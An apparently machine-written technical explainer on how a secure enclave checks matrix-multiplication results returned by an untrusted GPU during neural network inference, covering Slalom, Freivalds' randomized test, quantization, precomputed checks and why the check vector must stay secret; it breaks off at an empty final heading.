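# Checking results from an untrusted accelerator in neural network inference run by a secure enclave

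## What the enclave sends out and what can come back wrong

A secure enclave is a region of a computer, either a single program or a whole virtual machine, that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. A neural network inside an enclave is safe from tampering by the machine's owner, but it runs slowly because the chips that make neural networks fast, mainly graphics processors (GPUs), are usually outside the enclave. One solution, which researchers have pursued since about 2018, is for the enclave to stay in control but send the heaviest arithmetic to an untrusted GPU. The enclave must then decide whether to accept each result. It can test a matrix product against a secret random vector, mix in inputs whose correct outputs it already has, or have the same result computed more than once and compare the answers. This is worthwhile only if checking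 a result takes the enclave much less computation than producing it, as is the case for matrix multiplication.

### Enclave, attestation and accelerator

Computer scientists also call an enclave a trusted execution environment, or TEE. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) describes the two kinds that dominated early research. Intel's SGX lets a program set aside protected memory that even the operating system's kernel cannot read, while ARM's TrustZone, common on phones, splits the processor into a "secure world" and a "normal world". The newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine. Intel is retiring SGX in favor of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The host is whoever controls the rest of the machine, such as a cloud company or the owner of a phone that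 runs a company's private model.

Remote attestation lets a user across a network check that a genuine enclave is running the program she expects. The processor computes a hash of the enclave's code, a short number that changes if the code changes, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user verifies the signature, compares the hash with that of the expected program, and then sends her data over an encrypted channel. The signature covers only the code inside the enclave, so results from a GPU outside it need separate checks.

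An accelerator is a processor built for large amounts of parallel arithmetic, in practice usually a GPU. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) ran a small language model on one machine with and without its GPU. The ordinary processor took on average 13 times as long as the GPU, and the same processor inside a TDX enclave took 14 times as long, so nearly all of the enclave's slowness came from the missing GPU rather than the protection. In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) put the throughput of a server processor that can host enclaves at about 1.2 trillion operations a second, against more than 145 trillion for an Nvidia H20 GPU. The measured gap is much smaller than that ratio, probably because generating text is limited more by memory speed than by arithmetic, and the GPU's memory is only about eight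 times as fast. Some recent data-center GPUs have built-in protection, which Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found reduced throughput by 4 to 8% on Nvidia's H100 in *Confidential LLM Inference*. Most accelerators lack such protection.

### One layer, step by step

Most neural networks alternate between linear layers and activation functions. A linear layer multiplies a row of input numbers x by a matrix of learned weights W to give y = xW. An activation function changes each entry of y separately; ReLU, a common one, turns negative entries into zeros. With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the linear layer takes almost 17 million multiplications for a single x, and the activation takes 4,096 simple operations. Tramèr and Boneh (2018) presented *Slalom*, the system that many later designs start from, and found that non-linear steps made up about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, an image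 classifier.

Slalom therefore sends every linear layer to the accelerator and computes the activation functions inside the enclave. For example, a linear layer might have the input x = (2, 3) and a weight matrix W with rows (1, 4) and (2, −1).

1. The enclave writes x to memory that the GPU can read.
2. The GPU, which already holds a copy of W, returns y = (2·1 + 3·2, 2·4 − 3·1) = (8, 5).
3. The enclave copies y into protected memory, so that the host cannot change it between the check and its use, and runs the check.
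4. If the check fails, the enclave stops and outputs an error symbol, ⊥, in place of an answer.
5. If the check passes, the enclave applies ReLU, which here changes nothing, and (8, 5) becomes the input of the next layer.

If the host returned (−8, 5) and the enclave did not detect the error, the next layer would receive (0, 5), and every later layer would compute correctly on the wrong input.

The enclave computes activation functions itself, partly because they take little computation. They also don't satisfy f(x + z) = f(x) + f(z), the property that both the algebraic check of a linear layer and the masks that can hide its input depend on. For example, ReLU(3) + ReLU(−5) is 3, while ReLU(3 − 5) is 0. This division of work is harder to maintain for language models, because softmax, the non-linear step in their attention mechanism, works on a table that grows with the square of the prompt's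 length. Chen and colleagues send softmax to the GPU as well, with its own check.

This much traffic is practical only because the enclave and the accelerator share a machine. One pass of VGG16 moves more than 50 MB between them. Tramèr and Boneh still achieved 6 to 20 times the throughput of running everything in the enclave, while checking every linear layer. Gains on language models may be more modest. Batan Arachchige and colleagues gained a factor of about two by splitting the work between the enclave and the GPU, and they did no checking because they assumed an honest GPU.

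### How the returned y can be wrong

The GPU's copy of the weights may differ from the enclave's. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated one way to cause this with Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by accessing neighboring cells very rapidly. On Nvidia GPUs, the flips cut models' accuracy by up to 80%. A drop that large is easy to notice, but the attack in *TFL* (2026) is meant to be harder to detect. With typically fewer than 50 flipped bits, it makes a language model give an answer of the attacker's choosing to a few chosen prompts while still answering unrelated ones correctly. A customer who tested the model with her own questions would probably find nothing wrong. A host that controls the GPU needs no bit flips, because it can overwrite the weights or edit one y.

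A host may also cheat for money by running a cheaper model than the agreed one and keeping the difference, and there is evidence that sellers of model access do this. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three unofficial resellers of well-known language models, and the model's identity failed verification in 45.83% of the fingerprint tests, which try to recognize a model by its responses. Those resellers did not have to get past an enclave, so the figure is evidence that the temptation exists, but not of how often an enclave's host would act on it. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats a provider who sends only a small fraction of requests to the cheaper model as the hard case, because this saves money and leaves most responses unchanged.

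Sometimes y is a correct product, but for a different x. The host may resend an old result to avoid doing the computation or to keep the answer as it was at a time that suits the host. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) lists this kind of replay and rollback among the attacks a corrupted host can make on an accelerator. A check that only established whether y was a plausible output of the layer would miss this, so the check has to tie y to the x that the enclave has just sent.

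Hardware also fails without an attacker. Silent data corruption occurs when a processor produces an incorrect result and gives no sign of it. Little was known about the form such errors take in data-center GPUs, so *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) injected faults into a gate-level model of one, using three million simulator-hours.

Accidental errors and a hostile host call for different checks, even when they produce the same wrong y. Suppose the enclave checked only the sum of y's entries. It can find the correct sum with little computation. It adds up each row of W in advance, which gives 5 and 1, then computes 2·5 + 3·1 = 13, which matches 8 + 5. A stray bit flip in one entry always changes the sum, so this check catches it. But a host that knows the rule can return (9, 4), which also sums to 13. A designer concerned only with accidents can build for common errors, but one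 concerned with a hostile host has to assume that someone who has read the enclave's code will choose the worst error for her check. Such a host may know everything except the enclave's secret random numbers, and the checks that withstand it depend on those numbers.

### Integrity, soundness error and false alarms

The goal is that the enclave either outputs the correct result or stops. Tramèr and Boneh make this precise. Write F(x) for the network's correct output on the input x. A scheme has t-integrity if, for every input x and every strategy open to a host with realistic computing power,

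Pr[the enclave outputs something other than F(x) or ⊥] < t.

The bound has to hold for the host's best strategy, and the enclave's own random choices protect it. So t is not the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. If a host cheats every time, every accepted answer is wrong, but the enclave accepts very few of them.

The soundness error of a single check is the largest probability with which it accepts a wrong result. If the final output is wrong, some layer must have been the first to go wrong, and the enclave must have accepted that layer's result. With n layers, the probability of a wrong output is therefore at most n times the soundness error of one layer. Tramèr and Boneh set the soundness error to about 2⁻⁴⁰ per layer, roughly one in a trillion, so the host has at most about one chance in 22 billion of fooling the enclave on a network of 50 layers.

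A workable check must also rarely reject honest results, because an enclave that always stopped would have perfect integrity but be useless. Rejecting an honest result is called a false alarm. (Tramèr and Boneh use "no false negatives" to mean that their test raises no false alarms.) The more often a check runs, the rarer its false alarms must be. *API-TAIL*, which audits a provider from outside and reaches one verdict per audit, allows a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. An enclave that checks 50 layers for each of 200 generated words runs 10,000 checks per response. If each check had a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, the enclave would stop during about 63% of honest responses.

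*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) summarizes integrity as Output = Program(Input) and distinguishes it from confidentiality and availability. Checking integrity doesn't hide the input x from the host. When Batan Arachchige and colleagues let the GPU see unmasked intermediate values, they could reconstruct users' prompts from those values with almost 80% accuracy. Checking integrity doesn't hide the weights W either. The GPU in Slalom needs a plain copy of them, and keeping them from the host requires masking them too. Nor can a check make the host do the work. The host can return garbage and force a stop, or switch the machine off, so Chen and colleagues exclude denial of service from the attacks they consider.

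An unchecked error can make the result wrong and also leak data that a mask was supposed to protect. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* describes a host that adds a small error to a hidden value and watches whether the final output changes. If it does, the hidden value was close to a threshold, and the host has learned something about it.

The guarantee covers only the F defined by the weights the enclave was given. If those weights belonged to the wrong model, every layer would still pass the check. In Slalom, the enclave therefore sends the user the answer and a commitment to the model, which is a value that ties the answer to one particular set of weights.

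### Quantization and arithmetic modulo a prime

GPUs normally compute in floating point, which rounds the result of each operation to a limited number of digits. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total, so two honest machines may get slightly different values for xW, and a test for exact equality would raise false alarms. Whole-number arithmetic gives the same total in any order, so Slalom replaces every input and weight with a whole number, a step called quantization. It multiplies each value by 2⁸ = 256 and rounds, so 0.37 becomes 95 and −1.2 becomes −307. Their product is −29,165. Dividing by 256 twice to undo the scaling gives −0.445, compared with the true product of −0.444.

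The check then works modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. Modulo 101, for example, 9 × 12 = 108 becomes 7, and −7 becomes 94. This keeps numbers from growing without limit, and because p is prime, every nonzero number has an inverse, which the proof of Freivalds' test uses. But 108 and 7 can no longer be told apart, so p has to exceed the whole range of values that occur in the network. Slalom uses p = 2²⁴ − 3 = 16,777,213. Single-precision floating point represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly, so the network's whole-number values fit this fast format.

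Rounding the weights changes the model. It lowered VGG16's accuracy on a standard image test only slightly, from 71.0% to 70.6%, but language models seem to be affected more. When Batan Arachchige and colleagues adapted Slalom's masking and 8-bit quantization to a language model, none of 100 responses matched the original model's exactly and only about 20% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) agreed, although the responses stayed close in meaning. The enclave therefore guarantees only the quantized model's output, which may differ from the original's. Cryptographic proofs of inference have the same problem. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that they typically prove a whole-number version of the model, and that an honest provider running the usual low-precision software sometimes cannot produce a valid proof because the two versions have diverged.

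### The assumption that the enclave is sound

All of these checks assume that the enclave is secure. Tramèr and Boneh treat it as a trusted third party on the host's machine, and their probability of one in 22 billion depends on that assumption. *FlashProve-Next* objects that attestation merely moves the trust to the chip vendor's root keys, firmware and protections against side channels (leaks through timing, for example).

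Attacks published in 2026 partly support the objection. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a cheap circuit board that sits between processor and memory and drops chosen writes, so that the enclave reads old data as if it were current. On Intel TDX, they also used it to forge attestation reports. The attack needs physical access, which these enclaves do not promise to protect against, but a host that owns the machine has that access and can install the board in minutes. *Mior* (2026) needs only software to read and change the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines or to forge their attestation. *SKYFALL* extracts data from these virtual machines through the processor's cache.

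A leak alone can be enough to defeat the enclave's check on the accelerator. A host that can read the enclave's secret random numbers can work out an error that the check will accept. A host that can forge attestation doesn't need to defeat the check, because the user may be talking to a program that never runs one.

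## Freivalds' test of a matrix product

A host can use errors that cancel to fool an enclave that checks only the sum of a result's entries. If the enclave first multiplies each entry by a secret random number, the host doesn't know which errors will cancel. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test based on this idea in 1977. Slalom applies it to every linear layer, and several later systems use variants of it.

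### The procedure

Suppose the enclave has two n × n matrices A and B, and the accelerator returns a matrix C that should equal AB. In a neural network, each row of A is one input and B is the weight matrix W. The enclave works modulo a prime p and tests C as follows.

1. It draws a check vector s, whose n entries are independent random choices from a set S of numbers.
2. It computes the vector Bs.
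3. It multiplies A by that vector to get A(Bs).
4. It computes Cs.
5. It accepts C if A(Bs) and Cs agree in every entry, and otherwise rejects it.

The vector A(Bs) is the same as (AB)s, but the enclave gets it without ever computing AB.

For example, let p be 101, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). The true product has rows (2, 3) and (4, 7), but the accelerator returns 8 in place of 7. The enclave draws s = (5, 9) and computes:

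- Bs = (0·5 + 1·9, 1·5 + 1·9) = (9, 14)
- A(Bs) = (1·9 + 2·14, 3·9 + 4·14) = (37, 83)
- Cs = (2·5 + 3·9, 4·5 + 8·9) = (37, 92)

The second entries differ, so the enclave rejects C.

The enclave would have missed the error with some choices of s. The returned matrix is too large by 1 in its bottom-right corner, so the two vectors differ by the second entry of s, and the enclave misses the error only if that entry is 0. With s = (5, 0), both sides come to (10, 20). Of the 10,201 possible check vectors modulo 101, 101 have 0 as their second entry, so the enclave misses this error with probability 1/101. A bigger error would be no easier to catch. Spreading the error along the row does not help the host. If it returned (5, 6) instead of the correct (4, 7), the enclave would miss the error only when the two entries of s were equal, which also happens in 101 of the 10,201 cases.

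### Why a wrong product rarely passes

The same argument works for any wrong C. Let E = C − AB be the matrix of errors. The enclave accepts only if Cs = A(Bs), which is the same as Es = 0. Since C is wrong, E has at least one nonzero entry. Call the row that contains it (e₁, …, eₙ), and let eⱼ be the nonzero entry. To pass, the host needs

e₁s₁ + e₂s₂ + … + eₙsₙ = 0 (mod p).

Suppose the enclave has drawn every entry of s except sⱼ. The other terms add up to some number r, so the host passes the test only if eⱼsⱼ = −r. Because p is prime, eⱼ has an inverse, and exactly one value of sⱼ modulo p satisfies the equation. The enclave picks sⱼ from |S| different values, so it picks that one with probability at most 1/|S|. This is true whatever the other entries were, so the soundness error of the test is at most 1/|S|.

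The proof fails if p is not prime. Modulo 100, an error of 50 disappears whenever sⱼ is even, which is half the time. Ordinary 64-bit integer arithmetic has the same problem because it wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so an error of 2⁶³ disappears whenever sⱼ is even.

If C is correct, Cs and A(Bs) are equal for every s. In exact arithmetic the test therefore raises no false alarms, and a rejection proves that something went wrong. (With floating-point rounding, the enclave has to allow a tolerance and loses this property.)

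The test establishes equality only modulo p. If the host returned 108 in place of 7 in the example, the enclave would accept it, but a later step that treated 108 as an ordinary number would produce a wrong result. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, the trusted hardware therefore first checks that every entry is in the range from 0 to p − 1.

### Repeating the test

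The enclave can repeat the test k times, drawing a new independent check vector each time because reusing one would add no information. A wrong C is accepted only if it passes every time, so the soundness error falls to 1/|S|ᵏ. With arithmetic modulo 101, three repetitions bring it to about one in a million.

The enclave can reach a given soundness error with a large S and few repetitions or a small S and many. In the original version, as Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017) present it in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, every entry of s is 0 or 1. Each repetition then misses a wrong product with probability up to 1/2, so a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰ takes 40 repetitions. Tramèr and Boneh need only two because they draw entries from the roughly one million whole numbers between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹. One repetition can't reach 2⁻⁴⁰ with their prime,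 which is just under 2²⁴, because S can't contain more than p different values modulo p. Keeping the entries small also saves time. Each product stays below 2⁴³, and double-precision floating point is exact up to 2⁵³, so the enclave can add up about a thousand products before taking a remainder. A larger prime allows a much smaller soundness error. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* uses p = 2⁶¹ − 1 and three repetitions, for an error below 2⁻¹⁸².

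An enclave can also build the check vector from one random number r, as (1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹), a variant that Ji and colleagues mention. This takes less randomness but weakens the test. A wrong row passes if r is a root of a polynomial of degree at most n − 1. Such a polynomial can have n − 1 roots, so the soundness error rises to (n − 1)/p, or about 1 in 4,100 per repetition with Slalom's prime and n = 4,096.

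For a network of L layers, the bound is L/|S|ᵏ. *SLIP-SEC* (2025), which formalizes protocols for protecting a model's weights, gives the same bound with S equal to the whole field. However, it wrongly describes the bound as the probability that an accepted output is wrong.

### What the test costs

Each of the three matrix-vector products takes n² multiplications, so the test takes 3n², while computing AB by the standard method takes n³. For n = 4,096, the test takes 50 million multiplications and the standard method takes 69 billion, about 1,400 times as many. For non-square matrices, where A is m × k and B is k × n, one repetition of the test takes kn + mk + mn multiplications, compared with mkn for computing AB.

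Measured savings are much smaller than multiplication counts suggest. For square matrices with up to 2,048 rows, Tramèr and Boneh found that testing a product inside an SGX enclave was 4 to 8 times as fast as computing it there, whereas counting multiplications would suggest a factor of about 340 for two repetitions. Larger matrices overflowed SGX's protected memory, which slowed both testing and computing. On the same processor outside SGX, testing became 10 to 100 times as fast as computing as the matrices grew. Memory speed probably explains much of the shortfall, because multiplying two matrices uses each number many times once the processor has fetched it, while multiplying a matrix by a vector uses each matrix entry once. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* notes that for small matrices, reading A, B and C can make the test slower than computing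 the product, and it leaves the test switched off in every configuration it evaluates.

### One input, or a batch

Freivalds' test saves no work when the enclave has only one input. To test y = xW, the enclave has to compute Ws, which takes one multiplication per weight, as many as computing xW itself. It then also has to compute x(Ws) and ys, so it would do less work by computing xW without the accelerator. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Maverick*, a system that lets a weak computer outsource a language model's matrix-vector products. If the weights stay the same between inputs, the enclave can avoid this problem by storing Ws in advance.

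Setting most entries of s to 0 would save work, because the enclave would need only a few columns of W, but it would then detect a single wrong entry of y only if s were nonzero in that position. With 40 nonzero entries out of 4,096, it would miss such an error about 99% of the time. Merbaum and colleagues avoid this problem with an error-correcting code, which turns an error in one entry into errors in many, but this also requires processing the weights in advance.

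A batch of inputs restores the saving without any preparation. The enclave stacks b inputs as the rows of a matrix X, gets back Y, and tests whether Ys = X(Ws). It computes Ws once for the whole batch, and each extra input adds only one multiplication per input entry and one per output entry. The counts for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs are:

| Inputs in the batch | Multiplications to compute XW | Multiplications for one test | Saving |
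|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 million | 16.8 million | none |
| 32 | 537 million | 17.0 million | 32 times |
| 1,024 | 17.2 billion | 25.2 million | 683 times |

Two repetitions halve these savings, so a batch of two inputs would still save nothing.

Tramèr and Boneh multiply by the random vector on the left instead of the right. The enclave draws one random number per input, adds up the inputs with those numbers as weights, and runs the layer once on the combined input. It then checks that the result equals the same weighted sum of the accelerator's outputs. This takes as many multiplications as comparing Ys with X(Ws), and it works for any linear layer, even one that the enclave's software does not store as a matrix. But a mismatch shows only that some output in the batch is wrong, whereas that comparison, done row by row, shows which input the wrong output belongs to.

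Batching did not help with most layers in SGX in 2018, because the whole batch had to fit in the enclave's memory, which was limited to 128 MB and shared with everything else. It helped much more on the same processor outside SGX, so enclaves that protect a whole virtual machine, and have more memory, will probably benefit more. Requests may also have to wait until enough have arrived to fill a batch.

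### Convolutions

In image classifiers, most of the batch comes from a single image. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over an image with several channels, such as red, green and blue. At each position, it multiplies a patch of the image by the kernels and adds up the results to get one number for each output channel. If each patch becomes a row of a matrix, the layer is a matrix product with one row per position, so a 56 × 56 image acts as a batch of 3,136 inputs.

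To test a convolutional layer, the enclave draws a check vector s with one entry per output channel. It multiplies each output channel's kernels by that channel's entry of s and adds the results to get Ws, the kernels for a single output channel. It then convolves the image x with Ws and checks that the result, Conv(x, Ws), equals ys at every position, where ys is the sum of the returned output channels weighted by s.

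With 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 × 3 kernels, computing the layer on a 56 × 56 image takes 1.85 billion multiplications. The test takes 0.6 million to combine the kernels, 7.2 million for the convolution and 0.8 million to combine the outputs, which makes it about 215 times cheaper. (Tramèr and Boneh's formula for combining the kernels leaves out the factor of 9 for a kernel's area, apparently by mistake, but this hardly affects the total.)

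Combining the output channels saves nothing in depthwise convolutions, where each output channel depends on only one input channel, because the enclave still has to apply every kernel to its own channel. MobileNet, a classifier designed for phones, alternates these layers with ordinary 1 × 1 convolutions. Tramèr and Boneh also tried a version with no activation function between the two, so that the enclave could test each pair as one linear step. With part of the test computed in advance, the speedup over running everything in the enclave was 6.4 times, compared with 3.6 times for standard MobileNet.

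### Why the check vector must be secret

The proof assumes that the host chose its error without knowing s. If the host knows s, it can easily build a wrong result that passes. In the example with s = (5, 9), it needs an error row (e₁, e₂) with 5e₁ + 9e₂ = 0, such as (9, −5). It adds this to the true second row (4, 7) and returns (13, 2). The enclave computes 13·5 + 2·9 = 83, the correct value, and accepts. With a longer row, the host can set all the entries but one to any values and use the remaining one to balance the sum, provided that the matching entry of s is not 0.

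Fixed check vectors can miss errors even without an attacker. The Huang-Abraham scheme, a standard way to catch hardware faults, compares the sums of C's rows and columns with the correct sums, which is equivalent to using a vector of ones on each side. Ji and colleagues give an example in which the true product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6), and a fault swaps its columns to give (6, 5) and (6, 7). The row and column sums stay the same, so the scheme misses the fault. Memory errors commonly swap rows or columns in this way. A random s would miss this fault only if its two entries were equal.

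A test that needed no randomness would be convenient, but finding one that is faster than multiplying the matrices is a longstanding challenge, according to Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024). They found one for the case where only a small part of C is wrong. That doesn't help an enclave, since a hostile host can change every entry.

The enclave has two ways to keep the host from using s. It can copy C into protected memory before drawing s, so that the host can't change its answer even if it later learns s. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* does this, and also derives each check vector partly from a hash of C, which ties the vector to that result. Alternatively, the enclave can draw s in advance and keep it hidden, as Chen and colleagues do. It can then do some of the work before the input arrives, but s has to stay secret for as long as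 the enclave uses it. Either way, s has to come from a cryptographic random number generator whose state the host can't read or predict.

The enclave also needs correct copies of A and B. If it read W from memory that the host controls, the host could make the same change to that copy and the accelerator's, and the test would pass with the wrong weights. The enclave can prevent this by keeping W in protected memory or by checking a hash of the bytes it uses. It can't run the test with the hash alone, because computing Ws requires the weights themselves. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which develops proofs for language-model inference, points out that an outside auditor who has only a commitment to secret weights therefore can't carry out Freivalds' test without some further proof.

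## Precomputing the test for fixed weights

Freivalds' test takes little computation for a single input if the enclave has computed Ws in advance. A trained network's weights don't change between inputs, so the enclave can keep s and Ws in protected memory and reuse them for every later input.

### The precomputed check

During setup, the enclave draws s and computes Ws. Each time the accelerator returns a y for an input x, the enclave accepts it if

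y·s = x·(Ws) (mod p),

where the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A correct y always passes, because both sides equal xWs. A wrong y passes with probability at most 1/|S|, by the same proof as before, applied to the single row of errors y − xW.

The small layer from the first section has a weight matrix W with rows (1, 4) and (2, −1). If s is (5, 9) and p is 101, then Ws = (1·5 + 4·9, 2·5 − 1·9) = (41, 1). For the input (2, 3), the right side is 2·41 + 3·1 = 85. The correct result (8, 5) gives 8·5 + 5·9 = 85 and passes. The wrong result (9, 4), which has the same sum as the correct one, gives 81 and fails. If the next input is (1, 1), the enclave reuses (41, 1) and gets 42, which matches the correct result (3, 3), since 3·5 + 3·9 = 42.

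If |x| and |y| are the numbers of entries in x and y, a check takes |x| + |y| multiplications. Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, contains matrices with 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Multiplying one token's values by such a matrix takes 58.7 million multiplications. Checking the result with two check vectors takes 36,864, about 1,600 times fewer. Setup for the two vectors takes 117 million multiplications, as many as computing the product for two tokens, so from the third token on, setup and checking together take fewer multiplications than computing every product in the enclave.

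After setup, the enclave can drop the weights from protected memory. Merbaum and colleagues use the same form of check on a laptop that outsources Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 GB of weights. The laptop stores 84 MB of precomputed vectors and scaling factors and takes 8.5 milliseconds per verification.

For a convolution, the check vector has one entry for every output channel at every position. Checking the previous section's layer once, with 256 input and 256 output channels on a 56 × 56 image, takes 1.6 million multiplications, compared with 8.6 million without precomputation and 1.85 billion to compute the layer. Precomputation also makes it slightly worthwhile to check depthwise convolutions. With 3 × 3 kernels, checking one twice takes four multiplications per input entry, compared with nine to compute it.

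For a convolution, the precomputed vector Ws is as large as the layer's input, even if the kernels are tiny. MobileNet has 4.2 million weights and 5.5 million layer inputs, so its precomputed vectors take more space than the weights they replace.

Any change to the weights makes Ws useless. Training changes the weights after every batch, which is one reason Tramèr and Boneh leave checking it as an open problem. They suggest training with very large batches and checking each batch as a whole.

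### Slalom

The precomputed check comes from Slalom. When the system starts, the enclave receives the model, draws its check vectors and computes Ws for each linear layer. For each request, it checks every result from the GPU against the stored Ws. The GPU holds a copy of the weights, which the host can read. Two check vectors per layer give Slalom its soundness error of about 2⁻⁴⁰ (40 bits of soundness) and its bound of 1 in 22 billion for 50 layers.

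Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-6700 processor, which supports SGX, and an Nvidia Titan XP GPU. The enclave ran on a single thread. They compared Slalom's throughput with that of the same networks running entirely inside the enclave:

| Network | Weights | Inputs of all linear layers | Accuracy before and after quantization | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
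| VGG16 | 138.4 million | 9.1 million | 71.0%, 70.6% | 20.3 times |
| MobileNet | 4.2 million | 5.5 million | 70.7%, 70.5% | 3.6 times |
| MobileNet with fewer activations | 4.2 million | 3.6 million | not reported | 6.4 times |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 25.5 million | 10.0 million | 76.9%, 76.4% | 6.6 to 14.4 times, over five ResNets |

MobileNet gains least because its designers had already removed most of the arithmetic from each layer. To check a layer, the enclave still has to multiply every input and output entry twice, which is only a little less arithmetic than computing a MobileNet layer directly. Removing the activations between paired layers helps because the enclave no longer has to handle the values passed between them.

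The five ResNets have between 18 and 152 layers, and the gain usually rose with depth. Extra layers add to both the computing and the checking, but the deeper versions repeat the layers with the most channels, where checking saves most. Only the 50-layer version was trained. This does not affect throughput, since the number of operations does not depend on the weights' values, but it means that the accuracy loss of at most 0.5 points was measured on three networks.

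The enclave's own work was Slalom's bottleneck. The GPU accounted for at most 10% of the running time, so even an infinitely fast GPU would have raised throughput by only about 11%. Because the GPU was idle most of the time, Tramèr and Boneh counted only a tenth of its 85 watts toward Slalom's power use, and estimated that Slalom was 3.4 to 17.1 times as energy efficient as the enclave alone.

Slalom can also hide the inputs from the host. The enclave adds a random vector r to the input x before sending it, then subtracts the precomputed rW from the result. This masking reduced the gain on VGG16 from 20.3 to 10.7 times.

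### The effect of SGX's memory limit

VGG16's weights take up about 550 MB, far more than SGX's 128 MB of protected memory. An enclave that ran the whole network had to keep moving encrypted blocks of memory in and out, which is slow. Freivalds' test without precomputation had the same problem, because it also needs the weights. Precomputation cut the memory footprint to 36 MB, the size of one Ws per layer at four bytes per number. Slalom uses two check vectors, which by the same count would need about 73 MB and still fit.

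Almost all of this reduction comes from VGG16's last three layers, which are fully connected and hold nearly 90% of the weights but have few inputs. Without them, the network has 14.7 million weights, or about 59 MB, and fits in protected memory anyway.

Tramèr and Boneh repeated the experiment on the same processor without SGX, where the memory limit does not apply, and still gained up to 19.5 times on VGG16. This suggests that the 20-fold gain was not mostly due to a baseline slowed by lack of memory. The gain on MobileNet rose to as much as 8.9 times. SGX probably slowed both the checks and the baseline, so the two effects roughly canceled out for VGG16.

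The limit mattered more for the choice of check, because it ruled out most batch tests, which need no long-lived secret. SGX also made it hard to use several processor cores. With up to four threads in the enclave, Tramèr and Boneh measured no speedup for VGG16 and a speedup of less than 1.5 times for MobileNet. Outside SGX, using four threads widened the gap between computing a matrix product and checking it.

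Enclaves that protect a whole virtual machine, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, have largely removed the 128 MB limit. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) say in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that these and similar designs from Arm and Nvidia are beginning to ease the old constraints, but that limited availability and the difficulty of securing accelerators still restrict their use. Even with more memory, an enclave would still need to precompute the check for a single input, because the check would otherwise take too much arithmetic.

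### Using one check vector many times

When the enclave uses the same s for thousands of results, the host sees which ones the enclave accepts and could try to learn s from this.

The host learns nothing about s by returning correct results, because they pass for every s. If it then returns a wrong y, with error e = y − xW, the result passes only if e·s = 0. This condition does not involve x or W, so it is the same for every input and layer. Since the host has learned nothing about s so far, its first error passes with probability at most 1/|S|ᵏ, where k is the number of check vectors.

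Now suppose that the enclave rejects the result but carries on with the same s. The host can take the rejection into account when it chooses its next error. However, until one of its errors passes, the only answer it ever gets is a rejection, so it could have written down its whole list of errors e₁, e₂, …, e_q in advance. Each error on the list passes for at most a fraction 1/|S|ᵏ of the possible check vectors. The probability that at least one of q attempts succeeds is therefore at most

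q/|S|ᵏ.

With Slalom's parameters, a million attempts would succeed with a probability of at most about one in a million. (If the host chooses its errors at random, it is choosing at random between such lists, so the bound still holds.)

The bound can't be much better than this. In the example with p = 101 and s = (5, 9), the host could try the errors (1, 0), (1, −1), (1, −2) and so on. The error (1, −23) passes, because 5 − 23·9 = −202, which is a multiple of 101. The host would find it on its 24th attempt, and for almost any s it would find a passing error within 101 attempts. If the enclave drew a new s for each attempt, the probability that at least one of 101 attempts passes would be only about 63%.

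Only wrong results count as attempts. If the enclave stops at the first rejection, q is 1, and a check vector that has passed a billion correct results is as good as a new one. It also follows that the factor of 50 in Slalom's bound is cautious. The host's first wrong result either passes or ends the session, whichever layer it belongs to, so the chance of fooling the enclave is about 1 in a trillion for the whole network. (This argument needs exact arithmetic, in which correct results never fail.)

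### What the host learns from a verdict

If a result with error e passes, the host knows that e·s = 0, so every multiple of e also passes, for any input. In the example, the host could add (1, −23) or (2, −46) to any later result. Tramèr and Boneh save memory by using the same s for every layer, so the same error also passes in any other layer with outputs of the same size. The host could keep falsifying results this way until the enclave changed s.

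The host learns much less from a rejection, which rules out just the check vectors for which e would have passed. With Slalom's parameters, these are about one in a trillion of the possible vectors. This holds only if the host learns nothing except that the check failed.

If the enclave wrote both sides of the failed equation to an error log that the host could read, the host could subtract them to get e·s. In the example, the host could return a result with the error (1, 0) to get 5, then one with the error (0, 1) to get 9. After these two rejections, it would know s and could build as many errors that pass the test as it liked, however large p was.

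Timing could also reveal s. If the enclave skipped the second check whenever the first one failed, it would stop slightly sooner, and the host could tell which check had failed. The host could then find errors that pass the first check and search among them for one that also passes the second. With Slalom's prime, this would take at most about 50 million attempts, compared with about a trillion if the host could only tell whether an error passed both checks. The enclave should therefore always run both checks and report a single verdict. Tramèr and Boneh consider timing leaks a minor concern for neural networks because a network performs the same operations whatever its input, and the check should be written to do the same.

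### The rejection problem

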